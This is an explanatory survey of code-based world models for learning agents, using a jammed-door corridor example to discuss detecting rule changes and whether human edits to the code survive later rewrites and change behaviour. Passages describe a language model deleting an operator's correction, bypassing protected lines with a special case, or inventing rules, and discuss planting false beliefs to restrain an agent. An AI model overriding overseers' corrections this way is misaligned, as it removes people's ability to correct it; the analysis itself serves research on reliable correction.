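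Finding the right variable is difficult. If the first corridor is also shorter than the second, length distinguishes the two doors as well as rust does, and the agent needs a short corridor with a rusty door to tell which variable matters. *Schema* mentions Alice, an agent by Seo and colleagues (2026) that deliberately searches for such distinctions. When a revision explains new transitions but fails on earlier ones, Alice treats the conflict as a sign that its model lacks a distinction and uses that conflict to guide exploration.

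A variable can help even if the agent can't observe it. Suppose the agent can't see whether a door is jammed, but a jammed door stays jammed. From the start of the original corridor, where the way round is open, trying the door returns 4 if it works and −1 if it doesn't, while going around returns 0. Trying the door is therefore worthwhile if the chance that it works is above 20%. One failed toggle shows that the door is jammed, so the agent goes around. Without such a variable, a model like PoE-World's would treat the failure as chance, and the agent would try again.

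An agent could combine these remedies by keeping all its records, labeling them by environment, and replacing the labels with a variable once it finds one that predicts outcomes just as well. None of the experiments described so far compares the options, so this recommendation is based on the reasoning above.

### Tests in which a rule changes

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, test directly whether an agent notices a changed rule. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, some resembling board games or Atari games and others simulating things like plant growth. In the change-detection task, the agent first explores a world freely, with no goal. It then plays a version in which one rule changes when a hidden condition becomes true, and it must name the step at which that happened. The correct answer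 has a precise definition:

```
t* = the first step at which the observations so far are impossible under the old rules,
     although the observations up to the step before were still possible
```

An answer of t* or the step before it scores 1, and any earlier answer scores 0. Later answers score gradually less. Under the published formula, an answer of twice t* scores 0.71, and no late answer scores less than about 0.2.

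The language models did poorly. OpenAI's o3 scored highest with 22.2%, then Gemini 2.5 Flash with 20.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 19.8%, and Qwen3 last with 7.7%. Since even a very late answer scores 0.2, Qwen3 must have scored zero on at least six tasks in ten, either by reporting a change too early or by failing to finish. Opus 4.6 is newer than the others and clearly beat them on the whole benchmark, with 39.9%, but it was no better at detecting changes. The human baseline over all tasks was 90.2%. This reflects a strong player, because Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, while each model had one attempt.

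These models kept notes in a scratchpad and had no program to replay, so their scores are little evidence of how Schema would do. But the scores make it doubtful that a language model will notice a changed rule without such checks. In another AutumnBench task, where models fill in hidden parts of a scene, Warrier and colleagues observed that models often recognised a contradiction with the rules they had learned but relied on those rules anyway. *Code over Words* (2026), a paper on *Baba Is You*, is slightly more encouraging. It reports that when a rule made the player control a rock, a Gemini model switched to checking its reasoning step by step, which took much more computation. However, that game shows the altered rule on the screen.

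Even an agent that knows the old rules perfectly can miss a change. Warrier and colleagues built an agent that had the true program for each world. It took random actions, simulated the original and changed worlds side by side, and reported the first difference. It still did significantly worse than people, probably in part because random actions don't always trigger the change. In a separate test, an agent acting at random triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time on average, but never did so in two of the worlds.

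People explored more methodically than the language models did. After resetting a world, they tended to repeat almost the same actions, which helps isolate the effect of a single difference. The similarity between their actions before and after a reset averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Warrier and colleagues caution that this does not prove the resets caused the better scores.

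Randomness makes detection harder still. In a deterministic world, one wrong prediction shows that the program is wrong. In 17 of the 43 AutumnBench worlds, the same action can have different results, so a surprising outcome may be chance. For models that predict probabilities, Warrier and colleagues propose reporting a change only when

```
−log p̂(observation)  >  κ × (average surprise the model expects at this step)
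```

The left side measures how surprising the observation is, and κ is a threshold set using separate test data. If the corridor's door normally opens nine times in ten, a single failed toggle may not mean much. Under the model, the chance of two failures in a row is 1 in 100, and of three, 1 in 1,000. But an agent that gives up on the door after the first failure and takes the long way round will never collect that evidence or find out whether someone later repairs the door.

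## How can a person correct the code, and does the correction last?

An agent that has stopped trying a broken door may never find out that someone has repaired it, but a person who knows can correct the agent's world model. People can edit the program directly, describe the correction in words for a language model to turn into code, supply the knowledge before the agent starts learning, or change the records and tests that the program has to satisfy. An agent that keeps learning also keeps rewriting the program, so a later rewrite may undo the correction.

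### Editing the program

Suppose the door in the corridor is jammed and the agent doesn't know it. Someone who does can replace the toggle branch of the transition function with two lines:

```python
    if action == "toggle":
        pass    # the door is jammed, with or without a key
```

Toggling now changes nothing in the model, so the planner goes around the door, taking 10 actions and getting a return of 0. The edit requires no training or new data.

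*VisualPatchWorld* (2026), which presents a method for writing code world models of navigation and robot-arm tasks, argues for code because a person or an algorithm can examine and revise the rule behind a failed prediction, which a neural network does not allow. With this method, whether a correction lasts depends on which part of the model it changes. The method first runs short experiments to choose the general form of the dynamics, such as whether objects push each other on contact, and then fits the numbers in that form to recorded data. If someone corrects a number by hand and later reruns the fitting step, the new fit will overwrite the correction. A correction to the form would survive, because fitting changes only the numbers.

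### Stating a correction in words

Many people who can spot a fact that a world model gets wrong, such as a jammed door, can't write the Python or PDDL to correct it. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, used GPT-4 to let people make corrections in ordinary language. GPT-4 wrote PDDL for 41 actions in three domains, most of them for a household robot. A language model then translated the PDDL into ordinary language for a person to check. The person replied with corrections, for example that a robot can no longer pick up an item after mashing it, and GPT-4 revised the code in the same conversation.

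GPT-4's first versions contained 59 errors, 53 of them in the household domain. Three were syntax errors, which a validation program can detect. The other 56 were factual, such as letting the robot pick up an object that had others stacked on top of it. Fixing the factual errors took 59 messages. The person had to repeat one correction, and in two other cases GPT-4 had introduced a new error.

These experiments date from May 2023, so the error counts are out of date. The counts evidently depend a lot on the model. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350 errors in its own PDDL, and it could not fix all of GPT-4's errors when given feedback on them. Graduate students with expertise in PDDL found the errors, so the experiment supports the claim that a language model can carry out a correction, but it does not test whether an ordinary user would spot the mistake. It was also easy for the corrections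 to last, because the agent never revised the PDDL from its own experience.

*Generating Symbolic World Models via Test-time Scaling of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later exercise in which graduate students in AI and robotics used an AI agent to help them write PDDL for Termes, a domain where robots place and remove blocks. The code the AI wrote passed basic validation but often lacked proper preconditions. When the students wrote the code and used the AI to check its grammar, the logic was sound, but the code took several rounds to pass validation. The students seem to have been better at the rules and the AI at the syntax, which favours having people state corrections and a language model encode them.

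A correction can also be kept as text instead of being written into the code. The method in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) finds the first invalid action in a failed plan and adds a correction to the prompt of the language model that does the planning. A simulator or a second language model supplies these corrections, but a person could add them in the same way. If corrections are only ever added to the prompt, none can be lost the way one can when a program is rewritten, although the planning model may still ignore some.

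### Supplying knowledge before learning starts

Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2022), in *RLang*, designed a language for describing an environment to an agent before it begins to learn. An RLang program can cover transitions, rewards, useful abstract actions or advice on how to act. In RLang, the jammed door would look roughly like this:

```
Effect jammed_door:
    if facing_door and A == toggle:
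        S' -> S
```

`A` is the action, `S` is the current state and `S'` is the next state, so the rule means that toggling leaves the state unchanged. A separate line would define `facing_door`. The description can be partial. The program returns "unknown" for anything it doesn't cover, and the agent has to learn that part itself.

In one experiment, an agent had to cross a 6 × 6 grid with four lava pits. The supplied program described movement, walls and rewards, and the agent earned high returns early instead of first falling into the lava many times. The program's one error was assuming that every move succeeds, when one in three fails in the real grid. This rough knowledge could still help because the agent used it only as a starting point.

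How quickly experience outweighs the supplied knowledge depends on the learning method. One of the agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of each action's long-term value and moves it 5% of the way towards each new result. The direct weight of the initial estimate halves after about 14 updates. Another agent used RMax, which counts how often each outcome has followed an action and treats the action as understood after 30 observations. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues entered each supplied fact as a single observation, so if the next 29 observations all contradict it, the agent will give the supplied outcome a probability of 1 in 30. A false claim that the door is jammed would fade in this way once the agent tried the door. If the door really were jammed, each failed toggle would confirm the claim.

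Some of the knowledge people give an agent loses influence on a schedule, whether or not it is right. In a moon-landing task, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues gave the agent a hand-written rule for firing its engines. Either the rule or a neural network took control at random, and the rule did so less often as training went on. TheoryCoder, by contrast, kept its hand-written operators from game to game and revised only the code beneath them.

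Tang and colleagues suggest combining RLang with WorldCoder. The simplest way would be to start WorldCoder with a partly written program instead of an empty one. WorldCoder's loop would then check the supplied lines like any others.

### Changing the records or the tests

A person can also change the requirements the program must meet instead of editing it directly. One established format in planning research states these requirements as example plans. A positive plan must reach the goal, and a negative plan must fail at a stated action. For the jammed door, the negative plan would be "forward, forward, toggle", with failure at the third action. An algorithm or a language model then has to find a repair that makes every plan succeed or fail as specified.

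*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) compared a conventional repair algorithm with language models on 12 planning domains with deliberately inserted errors, such as a missing precondition. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of changes that passes every test. The language models received the faulty domain either alone or with the tests. For each of these two settings, the table compares the algorithm with the language model that passed the most tests at high reasoning effort.

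| Method | Proposed changes that were right | Inserted errors found | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional algorithm | 69% | 41% | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without the tests | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the tests | 85% | 83% | 92% |

The conventional algorithm passes every test by design but finds fewer than half of the inserted errors. Many repairs can pass the same tests, and the algorithm ignores names such as "open-door" that help indicate what an action should do. Language models use those names, but they can't guarantee that their repairs pass the tests. The 92% is an average over domains, and its standard deviation of 26 points is close to the largest possible for that average. The model therefore probably failed almost every test in one domain and passed nearly all in the others. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher ran each setting once per domain.

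A language model that repairs code by using names as hints might undo a person's correction if the correction is surprising. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher left out one domain because its names are misleading by design. A correct rule that a key keeps a door shut would look just as wrong to the model, which might change it back to the usual rule, although a test would expose the change.

Writing whole plans takes effort, and a shorter statement may be enough. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) reports that feedback about landmarks can improve generated PDDL as much as detailed feedback on plans. A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in any successful plan, such as "the door is open" when the door is the only way through a corridor. Software supplied the feedback in these experiments, but a non-expert could plausibly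 supply such a statement.

### When an edit survives in WorldCoder

WorldCoder is a harder setting for a human correction than Guan and colleagues' PDDL models because the agent checks its program before every action and has it rewritten after a failure. The analysis below traces the edit "the door is jammed" through the published pseudocode, without running an experiment. It assumes the buffer holds at least ten records, since the loop makes no checks until it does.

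| Situation | Condition that fails | Likely fate of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The buffer holds a record of the door opening | Data-fit | The language model removes it before the next action |
| No such record, and the door is the only route | Optimism | The language model restores the rule that a key opens the door |
| No such record, and there is a way round | Neither | The edit stays until a random toggle opens the door, or a rewrite for another reason drops it |

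In the first situation, a single record can lead the language model to delete the person's correction. If the buffer holds the six actions of the short route, only the record of the toggle contradicts the edited program. The repair prompt includes that record and the code that mispredicts it but doesn't identify the code as a person's correction, so the obvious fix is to delete the edit.

The search that chooses among programs also favours deletion. Tang and colleagues score each candidate like this:

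```
score = (records reproduced + F × starts with a rewarding plan)
        / (all records + all starts)

F = 1 if the program reproduces every record, otherwise 0
```

A "start" is the initial state and goal of a stored episode. In an example with 100 records from 10 episodes, one record shows the door opening, and both versions of the program find a rewarding plan from every start. The edited version fails the door record, so it gets no credit for its plans and scores 99/110, or 0.90. The unedited version scores 110/110.

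In the second situation, no record contradicts the edit, but no plan in the edited program reaches the goal. The language model has to add what is missing, and the obvious fix is to restore the rule that a key opens the door. If the person was wrong about the jam, the agent toggles the door and gets through. If the person was right, the toggle fails, the new record contradicts the restored rule, and the next repair removes it. The correction is then back in the code as something the agent learned. But the program again fails the optimism condition, and the language model has to invent another way to the goal, although none exists, because the loop has no way to conclude that the goal is unreachable.

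The score also counts the starts of earlier episodes. An edit that applies to all doors could therefore lose credit for a room the agent has already left, if the only way through that room was a door. It is unclear from the pseudocode whether the check before each action covers those old starts or only the current one. If it covers all of them, even a corridor with a way around the door would not protect the edit.

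In the third situation, the program fits the records and has a rewarding plan, so the planner has no reason to touch the door. Only WorldCoder's random actions, 5% of the total, can reveal a mistake. The published MiniGrid program has six actions, one of which is toggling, so the agent has a chance of 0.05/6, or about 0.8%, of toggling the door on each step it spends facing it with the key. Over 100 such steps:

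```
1 − (1 − 0.05/6)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.57
```

With only the four actions of the simplified corridor, the figure would be 72%.

The agent needs about 1,000 actions to spend 100 steps in front of the door, even if it always takes the route that faces it. The corridor has three equally short ways round, because the agent can move to the bottom row from the first, second or third column. Only the route from the third column has it facing the door, for one step in each 10-action episode. If the planner prefers another route, the agent will rarely be able to discover that the edit is wrong.

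If the edit is false, a random toggle opens the door, and the next repair probably deletes the edit because the new record contradicts it. If the edit is true, the door stays shut, the record supports the edit, and any later program without it will fail the data-fit condition.

Until that happens, no record tests the edit. When an unrelated rule fails, the language model returns a complete new program and may leave out the person's lines. The data-fit check would usually catch the loss of a learned rule, but not the loss of an untested edit. A person's knowledge is most useful where the agent has no experience, and the buffer has no data there to reveal that the edit is missing.

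### When old records overrule a correct edit

The data-fit condition can also reject a true correction. Suppose the agent learned in a corridor with a working door in the fifth column and has now moved to one with a jammed door in the fourth. A person who knows the door is jammed edits the code so that toggling does nothing. If the buffer still contains data from the old corridor, as a literal reading of the pseudocode implies, the record of the working door opening contradicts the edit.

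The language model will probably remove the correction, and the agent will walk to the door and find out that it is jammed by toggling it. The agent then needs 11 actions and earns −1, where the edited program would have earned 0. One point is a small loss, but people often correct an agent so that it doesn't have to make the mistake first. If toggling this door set off an alarm with a penalty of 50, the agent would incur that penalty even though someone had warned it.

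The person could write a narrower rule that the door in column four is jammed. This rule fits every record, because the old door was in column five, and it passes the check. But it applies to any door in that position, so in a third corridor with a working door in column four, the agent would go around unnecessarily. Adding a true-or-false "jammed" field to the state would express the correction properly, but then whatever supplies the state has to fill in that field.

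### Replacement by name in OCM

OCM, the agent that keeps object classes and procedures in separate files, handles conflicts differently. According to *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks*, a new definition replaces an old one with the same name. If a person changes `opens_for` in the `Door` class to return false, that version stays until the language model writes another `opens_for`, which replaces it even if the new one is wrong.

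Unlike WorldCoder, which rewrites the whole program, OCM writes code only for the definitions it has decided to change, so an update about keys or boxes should leave the person's door rule as it was. OCM also doesn't compare its code with old records, so those records can't cause it to undo the correction, but it can't use them to detect a wrong correction either.

However, the commit test can block a person's edit, or a correct update by the language model, when a self-test is outdated. If the person leaves a procedure that expects a key to open the door, that file will fail after every later episode, even if the agent has learned something unrelated. OCM then rejects the whole update unless the language model repairs the conflict within three attempts, and the quickest repair might be to undo the person's edit. Anyone who edits the object code by hand should therefore run the procedure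 files immediately and correct those that depend on the old rule.

### Making a correction last

The loop could protect the edited lines by discarding any rewrite that changes them. TheoryCoder is a partial precedent, as its repairs never changed the hand-written operators. In WorldCoder, protection would prevent accidental deletion but not resolve conflicts with the data. If an old record shows the door opening, every program that keeps the protected rule fails to match that record, and the agent may use up all 50 repair attempts before each action. The language model might also bypass the protection by adding a special case that opens the door before the protected line runs. If the door is the only route, the model might instead invent a rule that lets the agent walk through closed doors.

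A comment such as "confirmed by the operator, do not change" gives weaker protection. Each repair prompt includes the whole program, comment included, so the comment could help prevent the language model from deleting the correction by accident. But the checks only run the code, so a program can still pass if the model changes the correction despite the comment.

Recording the edit as a test gives it the support it lacks. In WorldCoder, the person could add a record in which the agent toggles the door with the key in hand and nothing changes:

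```
(s, toggle, −1, s, "reach the goal", 0)
```

The reward is the usual penalty for an action, and the 0 means that the episode continues. From then on, any rewrite in which this door opens fails the data-fit condition. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tried the general idea, though with inserted errors and ready-made tests. Their results suggest letting a language model propose a repair and having ordinary software run the tests, since even the best setting left some tests failing. However, a program could pass this one test without getting the whole rule right, by treating the door as jammed in that exact state and as working when the agent approaches from the other side. The person would do better to add several records, including one of a working door elsewhere if the jam affects only this one.

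When a trial is safe, a real observation is better than an invented record. The person can have the agent use one action to toggle the door. If the door stays shut, the buffer then holds real evidence for the edit, and if it opens, the person learns that the edit was wrong.

A person who makes a correct edit also has to deal with any old records that contradict it, by discarding them, labelling them by environment or adding a variable. An agent has the same options when the world changes, but a person often has information that the agent lacks. Someone who knows that the door jammed on Tuesday can discard the earlier records of it opening and keep everything else. In the six-action example, this removes one record and leaves five to protect the rules for walking. Without that knowledge, the agent would have to work out from its own failures when the change happened and which rules it affected.

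For the jammed door, the remedies work best together. Retiring the old toggle removes the contradiction, and a new test keeps later rewrites from dropping the rule. If the door is the only route, the optimism condition will still fail, so the person also has to change the goal or record in the loop that no plan exists. The published version has no way to record this.

### Correcting a belief or planting one

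Someone might also write "the door is jammed" about a working door, to keep the agent out of a room. The code is the same as for an honest correction, and the loop treats it the same way, but each successful toggle is evidence against the rule. A false belief planted this way can restrain the agent only until the agent finds out the truth.

In WorldCoder, this restraint is weakest when the goal is in the room behind the door and there is no other way in, because the optimism condition then prompts the language model to revise the rule that keeps the agent out. Even if there is another way in, the agent's random actions ignore the model, so the restraint has a 57% chance, as calculated above, of breaking within 100 steps in front of the door. Planting a false belief also makes the model less reliable for other uses. It would mispredict what happens when somebody else opens the door, and a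 person who later reads the code to check what the agent knows would take the false rule for a fact.

RLang has a separate type of statement for this purpose:

```
ActionRestriction leave_door_shut:
    if facing_door:
        Restrict toggle
```

This forbids an action without making any claim about the door, so no observation can contradict it. A similar restriction for WorldCoder belongs in the list of actions available to the agent, which is outside the world model, so rewrites of the program can't remove it. It has to cover the random actions as well as the planned ones.

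A penalty in the reward function is less likely to last. Suppose the person writes a penalty of 50 for opening the door. The optimism condition would still hold, because it requires a positive reward only for the last action of a plan. But the data-fit condition covers rewards too. If the environment gives the usual penalty of 1 for a toggle, a single record of the door opening contradicts the person's penalty, and the language model will be asked to correct that penalty.

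## Do human corrections change behaviour as intended?

A correction can stay in the program without changing the agent's behaviour. To work as intended, the corrected code has to express what the person meant and change the right predictions and no others. The planner then has to choose differently, if that is what the person wanted, and the agent has to carry out that choice. Researchers have tested most of these steps separately, but there is little direct evidence on how an agent behaves after people edit the world model it has learned.

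### When an edit changes the route

Take the original corridor, where the way round is open, and suppose the door has become stiff, so that it opens only after several toggles. The agent's program still predicts that it will open at the first. A person who knows better adds a counter to the state, starting at 0, and changes the toggle branch:

```python
    if action == "toggle" and ahead(state) == state["door"] and state["has_key"]:
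        new["toggles"] = state["toggles"] + 1
        new["door_open"] = new["toggles"] >= 2
```

The 2 in the last line makes the door open at the second toggle. If the door needs n toggles, the two routes compare like this:

```
through the door:  5 moves + n toggles,  return 10 − (5 + n) = 5 − n
the way round:     10 actions,           return 10 − 10 = 0
```

| Toggles needed | Actions through the door | Return | Best route |
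|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | Through the door |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | Through the door |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Either |
| 6 | 11 | −1 | The way round |

Changing n from 1 to 2 makes the model more accurate but doesn't change the route. The agent still goes through the door, which is correct because a return of 3 is better than 0. The correction only prevents a failed prediction at the first toggle. At n = 5 the two routes are equally good, so the choice depends on how the planner breaks ties, perhaps by the order of actions in the code. The edit makes the agent take the other route only once n reaches 6.

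An edit changes the route only if it changes which plan scores best. The door route starts 4 points ahead, and each extra toggle needed to open the door subtracts 1 point. The same threshold applies to edits to the reward function. If one toggle opens the door but subtracts c points, the door route returns 5 − c, so raising c from 1 to 4 doesn't change the route, but raising it to 6 does. If a wall fills the bottom row, the door route is the only one, so requiring more toggles doesn't change it.

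An edit can therefore succeed without changing the agent's behaviour. When it does change behaviour, the difference may not appear until the agent's third action, because one of the equally short ways round begins with the same two steps towards the door.

### Does the code express what the person meant?

The sentence "the door is stiff" doesn't specify whether the toggles have to come in a row, or whether the count is kept if the agent walks away and comes back. The code above keeps it. The code also uses one count for the whole state, so if the agent later extended the program to rooms with two stiff doors, toggles at one door could count towards opening the other.

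The best evidence on whether code edits do what was requested comes from video games. *World Editing* (Ku, Law and colleagues, 2026) introduces IGMBench, a set of 110 requested changes to *Minecraft* and *Terraria*. Eleven people with experience of modifying games wrote the requests, at four depths. Coding agents had an hour for each request and saw the requirements in ordinary language, but not the tests. An edit counted as a success only if the game built, loaded and passed every test. The table shows success rates for the three best systems.

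| Depth of the edit | Example | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Increase a weapon's damage | 96.3% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Entity | Add a monster | 86.2% | 72.4% | 58.6% |
| Dynamics | Add a dash in mid-air | 81.5% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| System | Add a skill tree | 48.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| All 110 edits | | 78.2% | 71.8% | 64.5% |

The other four systems succeeded on 31.8% to 60.0% of the edits. Every system did best on property edits, but the order of success rates on the deeper levels varied between systems. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, did better on system edits than on entity or dynamics edits. Each level has fewer than 30 tasks, and each system tried each task once, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 48.1% is 13 successes out of 27.

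Deeper edits also have to pass more tests, with a median of 15 for system edits and 8 for property edits, which alone would make complete success rarer. But property edits were still much more reliable when Ku and colleagues compared tasks with similar numbers of tests. Failed edits were often nearly right. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, passed 94.8% of the individual tests.

By this classification, changing a 2 to a 6 in an existing counter is a property edit. Adding a rule that a door can need several toggles is probably a dynamics edit, which is harder to get right. If these results carry over to world models, a program should be easier to correct safely when it already has named quantities for the things people are likely to correct.

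Of the 320 unsuccessful runs that Ku and colleagues examined, 272 (85%) produced a game that built and loaded but behaved wrongly. Property edits usually failed because of a wrong value or formula, while deeper edits more often failed because new content interacted wrongly with existing parts of the game. Checking only that an edited program runs would miss most of these mistakes. The coding agents seldom looked for them. GPT-5.6 Sol started the game server in 15% of its runs and wrote its own test in 30%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 6% and 16%.

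The tests measured only how the edited game behaved, and no agent planned with it. People wrote the requests, but coding agents made the edits. The game is also the world itself rather than a model of one, so an edit can't make it inaccurate.

### Changing the right predictions and no others

A correction can produce the right route even when the corrected world model is wrong. Suppose the door is completely jammed. The correct edit makes toggling it do nothing, but someone might instead edit `is_free` so that the door blocks the way even when it is open. The planner takes the longer route with either edit, so nobody could tell which edit was made by watching the agent in this corridor. But if an episode starts with the door already forced open, the second program wrongly predicts that the agent can't walk through, and the agent takes the longer route unnecessarily.

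Comparing predictions exposes the difference. The corridor has 92 possible states, not counting those in which the agent stands inside a shut door. With four actions, the transition function makes 368 predictions, few enough to run the old and new programs on all of them:

```
changed = { (s, a) : T_old(s, a) ≠ T_new(s, a) }

missed changes   = intended changes that are not in changed
stray changes    = members of changed that nobody intended
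```

The correct edit changes three predictions, for toggling the shut door from its left, from its right and from below. The edit to `is_free` also changes three, but for stepping into the open door from those same cells. It therefore has three missed changes and three stray ones, although it produces the right route. An edit can determine the whole route by changing fewer than 1% of the predictions.

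Large environments have too many states for this, so a regression check has to use a sample of them. The replay buffer is a convenient source, but it may contain few of the situations the correction is about. A good sample would also include states generated to cover those situations, such as the agent approaching the door from each side.

The regression results in IGMBench are encouraging but limited. Ku and colleagues wrote 225 checks across 30 tasks that compare the edited game with the original to test whether unrelated properties stayed the same. The seven systems passed between 96.9% and 100% of the checks they reached. However, most of the checks are for property edits, which are the least likely to disturb anything else, and edits that failed to build or load were never checked. We can therefore learn little from these results about how often a new rule for doors, for example, would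 damage an old rule for keys.

### More accurate predictions and worse decisions

Corrections that improve a program's predictions don't always lead to better decisions. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) had language models write Python world models for seven text environments, including ALFWorld, BabyAI, Wordle and an online shop. Each program tracks what the agent can infer about the hidden state, updates this after every action and predicts the text the agent will see next. A language model revises the program after wrong predictions, and a revision replaces the old version only if it makes fewer errors on a separate set of recorded episodes.

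Bai and colleagues compared two versions of PatchWorld. PatchWorld-Simple uses only the program. PatchWorld-Residual adds a memory of exact wording, which they call a human-specified bias. If an observation and action always led to the same text in the training data, PatchWorld-Residual returns that text instead of the program's output. The table compares both versions with three alternatives. Text overlap measures how many words the predicted and actual observations share, on a scale from 0 to 1.

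| World model | Text overlap | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| PatchWorld-Simple | 0.57 | 76.4% |
| PatchWorld-Residual | 0.69 | 72.9% |
| PatchWorld-Residual without a structured state | 0.56 | 48.4% |
| Word2World, a fine-tuned language model | 0.85 | 63.5% |
| None (ReAct) | | 74.4% |

The memory improved the predicted text but lowered the success rate by 3.5 points. The evidence of harm is weaker than this drop suggests. Over five runs, the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.8 points for the simple version and 2.3 for the one with memory. About two thirds of the drop comes from the Maze environment, where success fell from 100% to 83.3%. Maze has only 26 instances, and a fifth of them were used for testing, so one failed maze could account for that fall. Across the other six environments, the average drop is 1.3 points.

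The comparison is much stronger evidence that text overlap is a poor measure of how well a world model supports decisions. PatchWorld-Simple and the version without a structured state predict text about equally well, yet their success rates are 28 points apart. Word2World has by far the highest overlap but solves fewer tasks than an agent with no world model. Its predictions may get the standard phrases right but miss the detail that distinguishes a good action from a bad one. In the corridor, correcting the wall colour could improve thousands of predictions without changing any route.

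The decision procedure in these experiments also limits what an edit could achieve. At each step, a ReAct agent proposes a default action and up to four others, and the procedure adds actions that the environment offers, up to eight in total. The world model predicts the next observation for each listed action. A language model then compares these one-step predictions and overrides the default only if another action looks clearly better. Bai and colleagues found that the memory had not made the predictions for different actions identical. They conclude that the problem lies in which differences the language model uses.

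The same edit can thus have different effects with different planners. For the stiff door, the results would be:

| Planner | Door needs 2 toggles | Door needs 6 toggles |
|---|---|---|
| Searches every route | Goes through the door | Takes the way round |
| Looks up to 8 actions ahead | Goes through the door | Finds no route from the start |
| Looks 1 action ahead | Predicts that the first toggle leaves the door shut | Predicts the same |

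With six toggles, the door route takes 11 actions and the way round takes 10, so a planner that looks eight actions ahead can find neither. Every plan it considers has a return of −8, so it cannot rank them, and the correct edit has made this agent worse. For the planner that looks one action ahead, changing 2 to 6 makes no difference until the agent has toggled the door once.

The memory in PatchWorld also differs from a correction. The researchers applied one general idea to every environment, whereas someone making a correction usually wants to change a particular rule. Bai and colleagues did no user studies.

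### Does the agent act on the model?

The WorldCoder agent follows the plan its search finds, except for occasional random actions, so changing the plan changes its behaviour. In OCM, the code has less control over the agent's actions because the language model only reads it. The model may not follow a person's correction, just as it did not follow the faulty procedure for measuring melting points. One version of Schema had an accurate program but worked out its route by hand, and took far more actions than it needed.

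Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether language-model agents use a world model when they have one. At each step, the agent could act or first simulate an action and see the result. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, finding a place in a three-dimensional scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. The table shows results for five of the nine models they tested, averaged over the four tasks.

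| Model | Episodes with any simulation | Success without the simulator | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, two did slightly better and one stayed the same. GPT-5 did not use it in about four out of five episodes, so correcting one of its rules could not have affected those episodes. Frequent use did not guarantee success, since Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every episode and its performance fell the most. Some results did improve with the simulator, most clearly GPT-5's on the frozen lake, where success rose from 77% to 89%.

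Episodes with more simulations also failed more often, though this might only be because agents ask for more simulations when a task is hard. But when Qian and colleagues told the agents to simulate every action before taking it, performance fell further. They found that the agents planned repeatedly without making progress and misread the simulated results. Since the simulator was perfect, the difficulty lay in deciding what to simulate and how to use the results.

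The models in this study are no longer current, and Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. Newer agents may well do better. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra reads the environment's source code and writes a policy, a program that picks an action for each situation. The tasks include MiniGrid and multi-player combat in *StarCraft*. Zhang and colleagues report that these policies match or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience, and that access to the source code helps. This suggests that a capable model can work out suitable behaviour by reading a description of the world.

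In such a system, the finished policy runs without a language model and does not use the source code. If someone later corrects the description of the door, the agent will behave as before until the coding agent rewrites the policy. Zhang and colleagues used the environment's real code, so there was nothing to correct.

Corrections take effect more reliably when a planner runs the world model than when a language model reads its code, but the planner applies wrong corrections just as reliably. A language model might detect the mistake and disregard it, but it might equally disregard a correction that is surprising and true.

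### People who edit readable programs

An older study had people edit an agent's program and measured the agent's performance, but the programs were policies rather than world models. *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents LEAPS, a method that learns short programs for Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid, picking up and putting down markers. A typical line makes the robot move forward while the way ahead is clear.

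The participants had a basic understanding of programming but were not experts. They received programs that performed imperfectly on three tasks, and they could change up to three or up to five statements. The maximum return is 1.

| Task | Original program | After 3 edits | After 5 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a marker wherever there already is one | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Collect a marker from each corner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
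| Collect a marker from every cell | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Trivedi and colleagues report average improvements of 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. These averages depend heavily on the corner task, where the initial return was so low that it could more than triple. The mean return over the three tasks rose from 0.53 to 0.85 with three edits and 0.94 with five, increases of 61% and 78%, which are still large for a few changed lines. However, Trivedi and colleagues thank only three people for taking part, and results on the corner task varied widely after three edits.

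The participants also had a lot of help. The screen showed the robot carrying out the current program, along with that program's reward, the original program's reward and the best reward so far. They could try a change, see the result and try again. This kind of trial and error isn't possible with the door that sets off an alarm, but a similar screen could show the route the planner would take under the edited model, without the agent taking any real actions. It would show that changing n from 1 to 2 doesn't change the route, but not whether the new rule is true.

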